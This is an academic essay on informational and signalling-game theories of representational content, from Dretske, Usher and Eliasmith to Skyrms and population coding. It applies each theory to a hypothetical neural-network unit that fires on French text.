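It also tolerates imperfect correlations. To judge a conditional of this kind, we look at the cases in which o is not G and consider the one most like the actual case. Errors in less similar cases don't make the conditional false. A doorbell can carry information about today's visitor even if children rang it yesterday, as long as nobody would have rung it today if the visitor hadn't come.

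The theory suits a deterministic network because we can edit the input and run the network again. Suppose the unit fires on a word in a French sentence. To test whether the firing carries the information that the token is French, we translate the sentence into another language, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether the unit still fires.

The result depends on which language we treat as the nearest alternative to French. Suppose that the 10,000 French tokens and the 10,000 Catalan tokens form pairs of translations, and that the unit's response to one member of a pair is independent of its response to the other. The unit then fires on both members of 900 pairs, on the French member alone in 8,100, on the Catalan member alone in 100, and on neither in 900. If the nearest alternative to French is Catalan, 8,100 of the 9,000 French firings carry information about the token's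 being French. If the nearest alternative is English, on which the unit never fires, all 9,000 do. Running the network shows whether the unit fires after each edit, but not which edit is the smallest. The theory therefore requires a measure of similarity between texts. It does not require a source distribution, so including ten times as much Catalan in the sample would not change which French firings carry information.

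A further difficulty arises if Catalan is the nearest alternative. One of the 8,100 firings and one of the 900 might have the same activation, but only one of them would carry information about French. A later unit that reads only the language unit would receive the same number from both firings, so the difference in information can't explain how the later unit responds.

Scarantino objects to theories that leave out the recipient because what we can learn from a signal depends on our background data. Suppose a peanut is under one of four shells, and two players both see that the third is empty. If one of them has already seen that the first two are empty, she can work out that the peanut is under the fourth, but the other player cannot. On a theory that leaves out what the players know, the third shell carries the same information for both. Defenders of such a theory can reply that the difference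 comes from the information she received earlier, and this seems right.

Hilmi Demir replied to Cohen and Meskin in 2008 that their theory has none of the advantages they claimed for it and that it breaks a basic principle about conjunctions. A problem of this sort can arise with edits to the input. Suppose the unit fires on a French word in lower case, would not fire if the word were in capitals, and would still fire on the Catalan translation. Changing the case is a smaller edit than changing the language, so if the word were not both French and in lower case, it would be French and in capitals, and the unit would not fire. On their theory, the firing therefore carries information about the token's being French and in lower case. But it carries no information about the token's being French, because the unit would also have fired on the Catalan word.

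## Choosing one content by the strongest statistical dependence

A firing of the language unit raises the probability of "French", "Catalan" and many other properties. Some philosophers propose that the firing represents only the state on which it depends most strongly. They hope to keep Dretske's plan of explaining content by probabilities while allowing a signal to occur without the thing it represents, which his definition ruled out.

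### Usher's two comparisons

Marius Usher proposed such a rule in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). On his theory, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, whatever actually caused it on a given occasion. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, put the theory as two conditions. An internal state R represents S if and only if

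P(R given S) > P(R given S′) for every rival S′ in the world, and

P(S given R) > P(S given R′) for every rival internal state R′.

The pointwise mutual information between an internal state R and a thing in the world S can be written as log₂ [P(R given S)/P(R)] or as log₂ [P(S given R)/P(S)]. When we hold R fixed and compare things in the world, P(R) is constant, so ranking them by pointwise mutual information is the same as ranking them by P(R given S). When we hold S fixed and compare internal states, P(S) is constant, so we can rank them by P(S given R).

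The language unit fires on 90% of French tokens, 10% of Catalan tokens and 50% of "French or Catalan" tokens. "French" has the highest rate in the comparison among things in the world, so the 1,000 firings on Catalan are errors. If the source had ten times as much Catalan, most firings would be errors, but "French" would still have the highest rate.

Artiga and Sebastián object that theories of this kind make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what a frog's state means. The objection does not apply to the comparison among things in the world, because killing bees does not change the probability that a bee sets off the state. Their example of mimicry is harder to answer. Droneflies are harmless but look like honeybees. If each insect sets off a predator's state with a probability of 0.6, neither probability is higher, so by this comparison the state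 represents neither insect. Yet the predator's refusal to eat the insect makes sense only if the state means something like "bee".

The same comparison can never favour "French or Catalan" over "French". The firing rate for a disjunction is a weighted average of the rates for its parts, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Artiga and Sebastián object that some contents are disjunctive. Different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same responses in the eye's three types of cone, and a brain state that responds to two such mixtures seems to represent both. If one triggers the state slightly more often, Usher's rule excludes the other.

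For the same reason, comparing firing rates favours narrow classes. If the unit fired on 95 per cent of French verbs and 89 per cent of other French tokens, "French verb" would beat "French". A class containing just one token on which the unit fires has a firing rate of 100 per cent, so it would beat both.

Comparing internal states causes a different problem. Suppose a unit in the next layer fires on 9,000 tokens, all French. The probability of French is 1 when that unit fires and 0.9 when the language unit does, so the language unit no longer represents French, although nothing about it has changed. Artiga and Sebastián make this objection with vision and hearing, which may both track a moving object's path. Only one of them can represent the path unless the two are exactly equally reliable.

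### Eliasmith's rule for neurons

Eliasmith (2000), in *How Neurons Mean*, a dissertation in philosophy and neuroscience, uses two rules to make room for error. Writing M(R, S) for the pointwise mutual information between a neural response and a state, they are

content of R = the S with the highest M(R, S) under all stimulus conditions;

referent of R now = the S with the highest M(R, S) under the present conditions.

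Both rules also require S to be causally connected with the response, which for Eliasmith means that energy passes from one to the other. A neuron misrepresents when its content does not fit its present referent. The response of the blowfly neuron H1, for example, depends most strongly on horizontal velocity in the visual field. If an experimenter flashes several still lights in quick succession, the neuron responds as if something had moved. The referent is the set of flashes, but the content is still a velocity, so the fly misrepresents the flashes. Similarly, when the language unit fires on a Catalan word, the referent is that word but the content is "French".

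Eliasmith also considers a bird that would rather flee too often than too seldom. He proves that if "cat" and "not a cat" are the only candidates, the alarm depends more strongly on cats whenever a cat is more likely to set it off than anything else is. Suppose that a cat is present on one occasion in a hundred, and that the alarm goes off with probability 0.9 when there is a cat and 0.6 when there is not. Only 1.5 per cent of alarms are then correct. But an alarm raises the probability of a cat from 0.01 to 0.015 and slightly lowers the probability that there is no cat, so it means "cat". Under a rule that chose the most probable state given the alarm, it would mean "no cat".

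### The average over every token

Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, defends a rule called maxMI, which uses Shannon's average instead of the pointwise figure. It treats the signal R and each candidate E as variables with several possible values, and calculates

I(R, E) = Σ P(r, e) × log₂ [ P(r, e) / (P(r) × P(e)) ],

where the sum runs over every pair of values r and e. The content of R is the candidate with the highest I(R, E). For example, if a neuron helps people to recognise faces, and its activity shares more information with the distance between the eyes than with the width of the mouth, it represents the distance between the eyes.

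Heemskerk argues that neuroscientists already follow this rule without stating it. In one method, they record a neuron's spikes in response to many images and search for the combinations of image features that share the most information with those spikes.

A false firing lowers a candidate's score but doesn't rule the candidate out. For the language unit, "French" scores about 0.065 bits and "French or Catalan" about 0.061, so maxMI picks "French", whereas Dretske's definition allowed only the disjunction. "Not French" gets the same score as "French", so strictly maxMI selects the variable "whether the token is French", and we need the pointwise figures to show that a firing means the token is French.

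Unlike Usher's comparison of firing rates, the average depends on how common each language is. The table gives the scores in bits for three sources of a million tokens each. Each source has 10,000 French tokens, and the unit fires on 9,000 of them.

| Candidate | 10,000 Catalan, 1,000 firing | 2,000 Catalan, 1,000 firing | 100,000 Catalan, 10,000 firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
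| Catalan | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
| French or Catalan | 0.061 | 0.073 | 0.063 |
| A token on which this unit fires | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.136 |

With only 2,000 Catalan tokens, the chosen content changes to "French or Catalan". The unit fires the same number of times on each language as it did with the original source, and a firing still makes French 0.9 probable. But the new source leaves out 8,000 Catalan tokens on which the unit was silent, and those silences had weakened the statistical dependence between firing and "French or Catalan". In Dretske's theory, they made no difference to the information a firing carries.

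MaxMI also selects the disjunction in the last column, where only the amount of Catalan has changed. So the complaint about killing bees does apply to maxMI. A firing on a Catalan word is an error in one collection of text and correct in another, even though the network is the same.

### A candidate that always wins

The last row of the table is a more serious problem because its property, being a token on which this unit fires, has the highest score in every column. Knowing whether a token has this property leaves no uncertainty about whether the unit fires. The property's score therefore equals the entropy of the firing, 0.081 bits in the original source, which is the most any candidate can score. If the rule allowed this property as a content, every unit would represent its own firing pattern and no firing could be false.

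Excluding this one odd property is not enough. The exact text up to and including the token is an ordinary variable, and it also scores 0.081 bits, because in a deterministic network the text determines whether the unit fires. More generally, making a variable finer never lowers its score. The three-valued variable "French, Catalan or other" scores 0.071 bits, more than both "French" and "French or Catalan". Heemskerk recognises that there are infinitely many candidates and that the winner depends on which ones we compare. The rule therefore needs a restricted list of candidates.

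### Restricting the candidates

Banning any property whose definition mentions the unit would not be enough, though the ban is reasonable because we want to know what we can learn about the text from the unit. Somebody could still list the 10,000 tokens on which the unit fires, each in its context, without mentioning the unit, and the list would score just as well.

A preference for simple candidates selects among the possible contents. Eliasmith answers the problem of near causes with Ockham's razor, which he uses to explain why a "dog" state represents the dog and not the photons that have bounced off it. Sober, Shapiro and Roche suggest a more exact approach in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*. They treat hypotheses about meaning as statistical models with adjustable parameters, so that the Akaike information criterion applies. This standard criterion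 rates a model better for fitting the data and worse for each adjustable parameter.

Recording which of the million tokens make the unit fire takes about 80,800 bits. Somebody who already knows which tokens are French needs about 64,700 fewer. A list of the tokens that make the unit fire saves all 80,800 bits, but writing it out takes about as many, so it saves nothing overall. The list would also be useless on a new million tokens, where "French" should still work.

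Preferring simpler models does not restore "French" as the content, however. A model with separate firing rates for French, Catalan and other tokens needs one more number than a model with rates for "French" and "not French", but it saves a further 6,700 bits, so Akaike's criterion would clearly favor it. Yet the three rates describe how the unit responds, and they don't divide its firings into correct ones and errors. Simplicity also depends on vocabulary. "French" is short because English has a word for it, and the disjunction would be equally short in a language with a single word for French and Catalan. Eliasmith accepts this, since he thinks that being a disjunction is a feature of our descriptions and not of things in the world.

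Another proposal limits the candidates to natural kinds, the groupings that science finds useful. Artiga and Sebastián attribute it to Robert Rupert, who in 1999 held that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. He allowed a disjunctive content if several kinds cause the term about equally often and much more often than the rest. The restriction rules out the list of tokens, but it would probably also rule out many properties that researchers look for in language models, such as being sarcastic or being part of a legal disclaimer. Artiga and Sebastián add that Rupert's standard for natural kinds is very liberal, so it may still admit unwanted candidates.

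Eliasmith excludes candidates that have stimulus conditions built into them, such as "a dog, or this cat in this light", because the rule compares dependence under all conditions, and we cannot vary a condition that is part of the candidate's definition. This works for vision, where we can change the light and the distance without changing the animal. It is much less clear that it works for text. The word "chat" may be French for a cat or English for a conversation, and we can tell which only from the surrounding words. The context is therefore both part of what the unit responds to and a condition under which it responds.

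Heemskerk proposes three restrictions. Later parts of the system must be able to use the signal's values, the senses must be able to tell the candidate's values apart, and the subsystem's function must limit the list of candidates. In a language model, the first layer can tell all the tokens apart, so the requirement about the senses excludes very little. Later layers can use the fact that the unit has fired, so the requirement about use doesn't exclude the artificial property either. The requirement about function therefore has to exclude most of the unwanted candidates.

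Heemskerk takes the notion of function from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A part's function is what it contributes to some ability of the whole. A pigeon's wings have the function of enabling flight because they help explain how it flies, regardless of how they evolved. Heemskerk prefers this to a historical notion partly because the visual cortex of blind people takes part in arithmetic and grammar, which it did not evolve to do. (Theories that appeal to learning use history differently.) A part that doesn't make the contribution can still have the function, and so fail at it, if parts of the same physical type make the contribution in other systems. Heemskerk uses such failures to explain misrepresentation.

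Suppose the language unit helps a model continue French sentences. "The token is French" explains why raising the probability of French words after a firing usually improves the prediction. "The token is one on which this unit fires" doesn't explain this, because it leaves open why those tokens have French continuations. This difference seems to be the most principled reason for excluding the artificial property. But the choice of content then depends largely on how we explain the model's abilities, and the explanation may change with the ability we choose. If the same unit also helps the model tell Romance text from English, "French or Catalan" may explain that better.

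Artiga and Sebastián conclude that theories based on statistical dependence alone cannot succeed and need functions or something similar. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues instead that statistical relations and performance in sorting things into categories can explain misrepresentation without biological functions. The artificial property counts against this view if any categories are allowed. If someone first fixes the categories, as an experimenter does when choosing which stimuli to show, Usher's comparisons can be made, but the statistics have not determined the categories.

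### Ranking labels for a unit

Researchers who label a unit face the same choice. They can write down several candidate labels, use each to predict which tokens will make the unit fire, and keep the label that predicts best. If they score the labels by mutual information, they are applying maxMI to their own list, and a label they didn't list could score higher.

The choice of label also depends on whether labels are scored by mutual information or by the number of wrong predictions. In the original source, "French" is wrong on 2,000 tokens, the 1,000 French ones on which the unit is silent and the 1,000 Catalan ones on which it fires. "French or Catalan" is wrong on 10,000. With only 2,000 Catalan tokens, both labels are wrong on 2,000, but mutual information favours the disjunction. With 100,000 Catalan tokens, "French" is wrong on 11,000 and the disjunction on 91,000, yet mutual information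 still favours the disjunction. A label that covers many silent tokens does badly when errors are counted, but it can still score well on mutual information if it picks out a small part of the text that contains all the firings.

A probe works in the other direction, predicting a property of the input from activations. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use probes to argue that language models satisfy informational theories of representation, including Usher's. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Goldstein and Levinstein infer that activations which support such a probe likely represent the property, and at the very least share mutual information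 with it. The claim about mutual information is secure. But to show that the activations represent the property, a theory like Usher's or maxMI requires a comparison with rival properties, such as the sequence of moves, which determines the state of the board. A probe trained on one property does not make that comparison.

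## Signalling games between the layers of a network

Theories that assign content by statistical dependence are based on what makes a unit fire and mostly leave out what the firing does in later layers. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a simple game that includes both sides, with a sender who produces signals and a receiver who acts on them. Brian Skyrms later used the game to explain how signals could acquire meaning among creatures with no language, including bacteria.

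### Two states, two signals, two acts

In the simplest signalling game, as *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes it, a coin toss puts the world in one of two states. The sender sees the state and sends one of two signals, say red or black. The receiver sees only the signal and performs one of two acts. Each state has one right act, and if the receiver performs it, both players get the same payoff. Otherwise neither gets anything.

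The signals have no meaning at the start. The players do best if the sender uses red for state 1 and black for state 2 and the receiver acts accordingly, but they do equally well if they swap the colours. Lewis called each arrangement a signalling system. Because neither is better, the one the players settle on is a convention.

Lewis assumed rational players, whereas Skyrms lets them learn by trial and error. The sender has an urn for each state, with red and black balls for the two signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls for the two acts. On each round, the sender draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state, and the receiver draws one at random from the urn for the signal sent. If the act is right for the state, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind.

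Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind, and the first success comes in state 1, with red and act 1. In state 1 the sender will now draw red with probability 2/3, and on seeing red the receiver will perform act 1 with probability 2/3. In state 2, the chance of the right act is now only 1/3 if the sender draws red, but still 1/2 if it draws black. If the next round is a success in state 2, the probability that the signal was black is therefore 3/5. A chance success with red in state 1 has made black more likely to be reinforced in state 2. Skyrms cites a 2008 proof that this process reaches a signalling system with probability one.

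The coin has to be fair, however. If state 1 had a probability of 0.98, a receiver who ignored the signals and always performed act 1 would be right 98 per cent of the time. If the sender also sent red in both states, the receiver would gain nothing by attending to the signal, because it never varies, and the sender would gain nothing by distinguishing the states, because the receiver ignores the signal. This is called a pooling equilibrium, and Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, finds that evolving populations are more likely to end in one when the states' probabilities are more unequal.

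Skyrms also considers a game with three states but only two signals and two acts. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 is right in state 3. In state 2, act 1 has a payoff of 1 − e and act 2 has a payoff of e. The best arrangement uses one signal for states 1 and 2 if e is below a half, and one signal for states 2 and 3 if e is above a half. In simulations, the players find this arrangement. The payoffs determine which states share a signal, as the gears determined which speeds shared a tone in Dretske's example. Similarly, a unit in a network might come to fire on both French and Catalan because the same later processing suits both.

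### A list of changes as the content

Skyrms takes the content of a signal to be the changes it makes to the probabilities of all the states. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, writes this for three states as the vector, or list,

⟨ log₂ [P(S₁ given signal) / P(S₁)], log₂ [P(S₂ given signal) / P(S₂)], log₂ [P(S₃ given signal) / P(S₃)] ⟩.

Each entry is the pointwise mutual information for one state. The quantity of information in the signal is the average of the entries, weighted by how probable each state is given the signal. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use it to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another.

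With the states in the order French, Catalan and other, a firing of the language unit has the content ⟨6.49, 3.32, −∞⟩. Its quantity of information is

0.9 × 6.49 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 6.17 bits,

where "other" contributes nothing because its probability after a firing is zero. Silence has the content ⟨−3.31, −0.14, 0.01⟩, which averages to only about 0.01 bits. If we weight the two quantities by how often the unit fires and how often it is silent, we get back the unit's mutual information with language, 0.071 bits.

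Skyrms obtains a proposition from the vector by joining with "or" all the states whose entries are not minus infinity, since these are the states the signal does not rule out. When the unit fires, the proposition is "French or Catalan", as it was under Dretske's definition. If the unit fired only on French tokens, the vector would be ⟨6.64, −∞, −∞⟩ and the proposition would be "French". Dretske's theory is therefore a limiting case of Skyrms's. Silence rules out none of the three states, so it has no propositional content, though it does have informational content.

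A signal that carries a proposition can also differ only slightly from one that carries none. Suppose again that the unit fires once more, on a Portuguese token, which counts as "other". The third entry changes from minus infinity to about −13.3. Every state is now possible, so the proposition disappears, but the quantity of information falls by only 0.002 bits.

A signal also carries information about what the receiver will do, which Skyrms treats in the same way as information about the state. Neither kind guarantees success. If the sender always distinguishes the two states but the receiver always performs the wrong act, both quantities are at their maximum. Skyrms therefore says that information about the state passes perfectly only if the receiver acts as it would with direct knowledge of the state.

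### Whether such a signal can be false

Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, shows that no signal can be false on Skyrms's account. A signal is false when it occurs in a state that its proposition excludes, but the proposition excludes only states in which the signal has zero probability of occurring. If these probabilities are frequencies, as Skyrms takes them to be, the signal never occurs in those states.

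Birch's remedy is to define a signal's content by the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, which has exactly one signal for each state. In his example, an animal may ask a relative for water. At some equilibria, needy animals always ask and healthy ones sometimes do, so asking rules out neither condition. The smallest change to the costs and benefits that would create a separating equilibrium usually creates one at which only needy animals ask. Asking then has the content "needy", and a healthy animal that asks sends a false signal.

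This would allow for errors by the language unit, but only once somebody has chosen the states. The unit has only two signals, firing and silence, so they cannot match the three states French, Catalan and other one to one. If we divide tokens into French and the rest, the unit's nearest separating arrangement is to fire on French alone, so its firings on Catalan are false. The same firings are true if we instead group French and Catalan together. Birch acknowledges this difficulty, which he calls the partition problem, and offers no solution. He points out that it affects every theory of content based on information. Vervet monkeys, for instance, sometimes give their leopard call for a cheetah, which is an error only if leopards and cheetahs are separate states.

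For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of any other. This definition is too broad to identify errors. When the language unit fires on a French token, it multiplies the probability of Catalan by ten, so even its correct firings would contain misinformation. Godfrey-Smith objects to a similar result in one of Skyrms's games, in which the sender uses one message for two states. He thinks the message is true but weaker than it could have been.

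Godfrey-Smith, like Scarantino, also objects that a receiver needs information about how the world probably is, not only about what has changed. He adds that once a signal provides this, the size of the change is of no further use. On his alternative, a firing has the content ⟨0.9, 0.1, 0⟩, the probabilities that hold once the unit has fired. Inaccuracy then comes in degrees, measured as log₂ [1 / P(actual state given signal)]. The inaccuracy of a firing is 0.15 bits on a French token and 3.32 bits on a Catalan one.

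On this alternative, a signal that changes no probabilities, like the reading of a stuck petrol gauge, would still have content, because it still has a list of probabilities. Godfrey-Smith suggests that if none of the possible signals would change the probabilities, they are not signals. He sees no problem if only some of them leave the probabilities unchanged. For example, if the chance of rain is even before any report, a weather report that puts it at even can still be a signal, so long as other possible reports would give a different chance. He doubts that we need to choose between the two lists, since a signal can have many relations to the world that matter for different purposes.

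### The vector as a complete semantics

Isaac, in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends the stronger view that Skyrms's vector is the whole meaning of a natural sign. In his view, a semantics must assign each sign a single object that captures all of its content and that we can evaluate against the world. The vector is such an object, and the distance between two vectors measures how similar their signs are in meaning. Dark clouds and low air pressure change the probabilities of much the same events, so their vectors lie close together.

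He supports the claim with John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy's experiments on words. For each word in a large collection of text, they listed its pointwise mutual information with the words that appeared near it. They then tested the lists on tasks such as synonym questions from an English-language examination. The lists did better than any other kind they tried when every negative entry was replaced by zero. The unaltered lists did worst, because large negative entries made the lists for words with similar meanings less alike.

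Isaac blames the limited amount of text, in which two words may fail to occur together by chance. This is plausible, but it weakens the experiments' support for the full vector. The entries that Bullinaria and Levy removed include those from which Skyrms recovers propositions. Similarly, 980,000 tokens without a firing do not prove that the language unit never fires on other languages.

On Isaac's view, a firing on a Catalan token is not an error, because the firing really does make French more probable. He suggests, however, that error may arise when the probabilities change. With ten times as much Catalan in the source, the firing's vector changes, and only 47 per cent of firings are on French. If a model trained on the original source were run on this one, its later layers would still respond to a firing as they did when the figure was 90 per cent. This is a mismatch, but it applies to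 the firings as a group and doesn't single out the ones on Catalan tokens.

### Content from what keeps the signal in use

Godfrey-Smith noted that a signal may persist because of a state that it makes only slightly more probable. A monkey's snake call may usually be a false alarm, but monkeys still run when they hear it because there is occasionally a snake. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) build on this idea in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* to define functional content. They use it alongside informational content, which they treat as the list of the states' probabilities given the signal.

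A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that some process of selection maintains, and only if the receiver responds to it differently from some other signal. We first find the baseline, the average payoff from the best act that the receiver could perform without any signals. When the players share their payoffs and the receiver makes one response to the signal, the weight of each state is

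P(state given signal) × (payoff in that state − baseline),

or zero if the payoff is not above the baseline. We then scale the weights so that they add up to one.

One of their examples has three equally probable states and two signals. The first signal occurs in states 1 and 2, and the receiver's response to it has a payoff of 7 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Without signals, the best single act has an average payoff of 4. The response does no better than this in state 2, so state 2 gets no weight. The functional content is therefore "state 1", while the informational content is "state 1 or state 2".

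Shea and colleagues use the idea to explain deception. High-quality males always send a costly display and low-quality males sometimes do. Females sometimes accept males who display, which benefits both sides only if the male is high-quality. The display rules out neither kind of male, but its functional content is "high quality", so it is false when a low-quality male sends it. Shea and colleagues describe this as their first case of false content, but by their definition the first signal in the three-state example also seems to be false whenever it occurs in state 2.

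To apply the definition to a language model, we can use its success at predicting the next token as the payoff. The loss is log₂ (1 / p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a smaller loss is a better payoff. But an average baseline is a problem, because some texts are harder to predict than others. Suppose that without the language unit's signal the model loses 3 bits per token on average and 5 bits per token on French. When the unit fires, the loss on French falls to 4 bits. The signal helps, but 4 bits is still worse than the average of 3, so French gets no weight. A better baseline would be the 5-bit loss on French without the signal. Shea and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, a more local baseline, for games in which sending a signal itself reduces the payoff.

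With that change, suppose that later layers respond to a firing by raising the probability of French words, which improves prediction by 1 bit on French tokens and worsens it by 1 bit on Catalan ones. The functional content is ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, or "French", and the 1,000 firings on Catalan are false. Under mutual information, the best candidate for the content was always the list of texts that make the unit fire, but here it is not automatically the best. The content now depends on the benefit in each state, although we still have to say what the states are.

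### Layers as sender and receiver

In the analogy with a network, the layers up to the language unit are the sender, the layers after it are the receiver, and training is the reinforcement. One can divide the network after any layer, so each layer between the first and the last is part of the sender in some divisions and part of the receiver in others. Skyrms describes chains of this kind, in which a middle player receives one signal and sends another, and he reports that in simulations of these chains, simple reinforcement led to signalling systems.

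Much of the analogy holds. The weights start out random, so no unit has a role at first. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, just as a signalling system works equally well with its colours swapped. To that extent, it is a matter of convention which unit comes to respond to French.

The earlier and later layers also have the same payoff, because training adjusts all the weights to reduce one loss. There is therefore no conflict of interest, and we do not need the part of the theory that deals with deception, in which a sender benefits from misleading a receiver. We can still ask whether a firing is false.

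The two sides also adapt to each other. In a very simple network, let x be 1 for a French token and 0 otherwise. The unit's activation is a × x, and the next layer multiplies it by b, so the effect on the output is a × b × x. The usual training method changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would alter the loss. That amount is proportional to the other weight, so neither weight changes while the other is zero. If both are zero, they stay at zero, as in pooling, where neither player gains by changing alone. But random starting weights are almost never exactly zero, and two nonzero weights, however small, can reinforce each other.

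Training a network differs from learning by drawing balls from urns, because it calculates a direction of change for every weight, even after a bad prediction. The game doesn't depend on one learning rule, so this difference is less important than the fact that training usually stops before the weights have settled exactly. Functional content requires an equilibrium, so its definition applies to a trained network approximately at best.

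A more serious difference is that a network has no fixed set of signals. The game's signals are red and black, but an activation can take many values. If we count each exact value as a signal, most firings in our sample probably identify their token's language, so their functional content cannot be false. If we count all the firings as one signal, a thousand of them may be false. So whether the unit makes errors depends on which activations we group together.

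There is also no fixed set of acts for a later layer to choose from. The layer produces another long list of numbers, and even the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. We could group activations that have similar effects on these outputs, as Chater's remarks about description suggested, but we would then have to decide how similar the effects must be.

An activation also has many receivers, since every unit in the next layer can use it and, in most language models, later layers can read it too. Suppose that besides the layers that raise the probability of French words, others respond to a firing by lowering the probability of English words, which saves 1 bit on French and 1 bit on Catalan. The functional content of this second response is ⟨0.9, 0.1, 0⟩, or "French or Catalan". If the savings add up, the two responses together save 2 bits on French and nothing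 on Catalan, so the content is "French" again. A further saving of 0.1 bits on Catalan would give ⟨0.994, 0.006, 0⟩, which makes the content a disjunction again. Because such a small change in savings can change the proposition while the vector changes only slightly, the vector seems the safer description for a network.

Skyrms includes games with several receivers, but in his main example the sender gives each receiver a separate signal, and each combination of their acts pays off in exactly one state. In a network, the receivers all get the same activation but apply different weights to it. One can give each receiver its own content, as in the example above, but then there may be as many contents as units in the later layers.

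Each receiver also has many senders. Skyrms imagines a monkey that learns from one caller that there is a snake or a leopard, and from another that there is no snake. It has to combine the two signals to work out that there is a leopard. The French unit combines signals in the same way when it fires because the language unit fires and a Catalan unit doesn't. The vector for the combined signals can't be worked out from their separate vectors alone because, as Isaac points out, the vector for two events together depends on how often they occur together.

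Receivers in the usual signalling games treat a message with several parts as a whole. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) reports that when these receivers lose the information from one part, they lose the information from the others too. The paper proposes receivers that learn from each part separately. A layer that sums weighted activations is closer to the proposed receivers, because removing one activation leaves the others' contributions to the sum unchanged. But the function the layer applies to the sum can make the effect of one activation depend on the rest. For instance, if a unit fires only when its sum is above zero, the same activation may make it fire in one context and have no effect in another.

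## Population codes in the brain and what decoding them shows

A later layer in a network adds up the activations of thousands of units, so no single unit has to determine the result. Neuroscientists studied a similar but noisier arrangement in the brain long before language models existed. A neuron in the cortex responds to a wide range of stimuli or movements, and its response to the same one varies each time. Neuroscientists therefore developed methods for decoding whole populations of neurons, but they still disagree about what successful decoding proves.

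### Voting for a direction

A neuron's tuning curve gives its average firing rate for each value of some quantity, such as the direction of an arm movement. In early experiments by Apostolos Georgopoulos and his colleagues, which *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes, a monkey moved a handle from a central light to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on. About 75 per cent of the cells active in its primary motor cortex fired fastest for movements in one preferred direction, and gradually less for directions further from it. A simple formula for such a curve is

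rate = b + k × cos(angle between the movement and the preferred direction),

where b is the average over all directions and k is the height of the peak above that average. The actual rate on any one reach differs from the curve, and neuroscientists call the difference trial-to-trial noise.

Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate Motor Cortex and Free Arm Movements to Visual Targets*, analysed 475 directionally tuned cells from two rhesus monkeys that reached for eight targets in three-dimensional space. They represented each cell as an arrow along its preferred direction, with a length given by the change in the cell's firing rate from a baseline. If the cell slowed down, its arrow pointed the opposite way. The population vector is the sum of these arrows.

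On average, the population vector was 14.6° away from the actual direction of movement. Adding cells made the vector's direction less variable, but the improvement had largely levelled off by about 150 cells. Georgopoulos and his colleagues recalculated the vector every 20 milliseconds from the recorded rates. In one example, it pointed in the direction of the reach 160 milliseconds before the arm began to move.

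They tried twelve ways of measuring the strength of a vote, and the average error ranged from 9.8° to 34.9° depending on the measure. They also showed that the vote is exactly right if the tuning curves are symmetrical, the preferred directions are spread evenly, and b and k are unrelated to the preferred direction.

### Four neurons and one direction

To see how the vote works, suppose four neurons prefer movements to the east, north, west and south, and each has an average rate of 20 spikes per second and a peak of 30. If the arm moves 37° north of east, an angle with a cosine of 0.8 and a sine of 0.6, their tuning curves give rates of 28, 26, 12 and 14.

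Without noise, the east neuron's rate of 28 would fit a movement 37° north or south of east, and the north neuron's rate of 26 would fit one 37° north of east or west. Only the actual direction, 37° north of east, fits both rates. In the vote, the east and west neurons contribute 8 + 8 = 16 towards the east, and the north and south neurons contribute 6 + 6 = 12 towards the north, so the resulting arrow also points 37° north of east.

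Now suppose each rate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. On one reach, the rates might be 33, 24, 10 and 17. The votes add up to 23 towards the east and 7 towards the north, which gives a direction of 17° and is off by 20°.

A maximum-likelihood decoder picks the direction that would have made the observed rates most probable. With four evenly spaced neurons and equal noise, it always gives the same answer as the vote. If one neuron were much noisier than the others, the decoder would give it less weight, but the simple vote would not.

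Fisher information measures how precisely any decoder could estimate the direction. For independent normal noise of fixed size, it is

Fisher information = sum over neurons of (slope of the tuning curve)² / (variance of the noise).

A decoder that is right on average cannot have a standard error smaller than 1 divided by the square root of this sum. At 37°, the east and west curves have slopes of 6 spikes per second per radian, ignoring the sign, and the north and south curves have slopes of 8. With a variance of 25, the sum is 1.44 + 2.56 + 1.44 + 2.56 = 8, so the smallest possible standard error is 0.35 radians, or about 20°. With the north neuron alone, it would be 36°, and a decoder still could not distinguish 37° north of east from 37° north of west. Fisher information does not reflect that ambiguity because it measures only how well a decoder can separate neighbouring directions.

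A neuron contributes no Fisher information at the peak of its tuning curve, because the slope there is zero. Its firing rate is therefore a poor guide to small changes around the direction that makes it fire fastest, even if we name the neuron after that direction.

### Noise that more neurons cannot remove

With more neurons of the same kind, evenly spaced, the Fisher information is twice the number of neurons, so adding neurons can make the error as small as we like. This assumes that each neuron's noise is independent of the others'. Georgopoulos and his colleagues also assumed this when they simulated trial-to-trial noise, drawing each cell's rate separately.

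Shared noise is not always harmful. If all four rates rise by 7, the increases in opposing neurons cancel and the population vector does not change. *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (2021) reviews recordings from the retina and cortex in which some patterns of correlated noise improve the coding.

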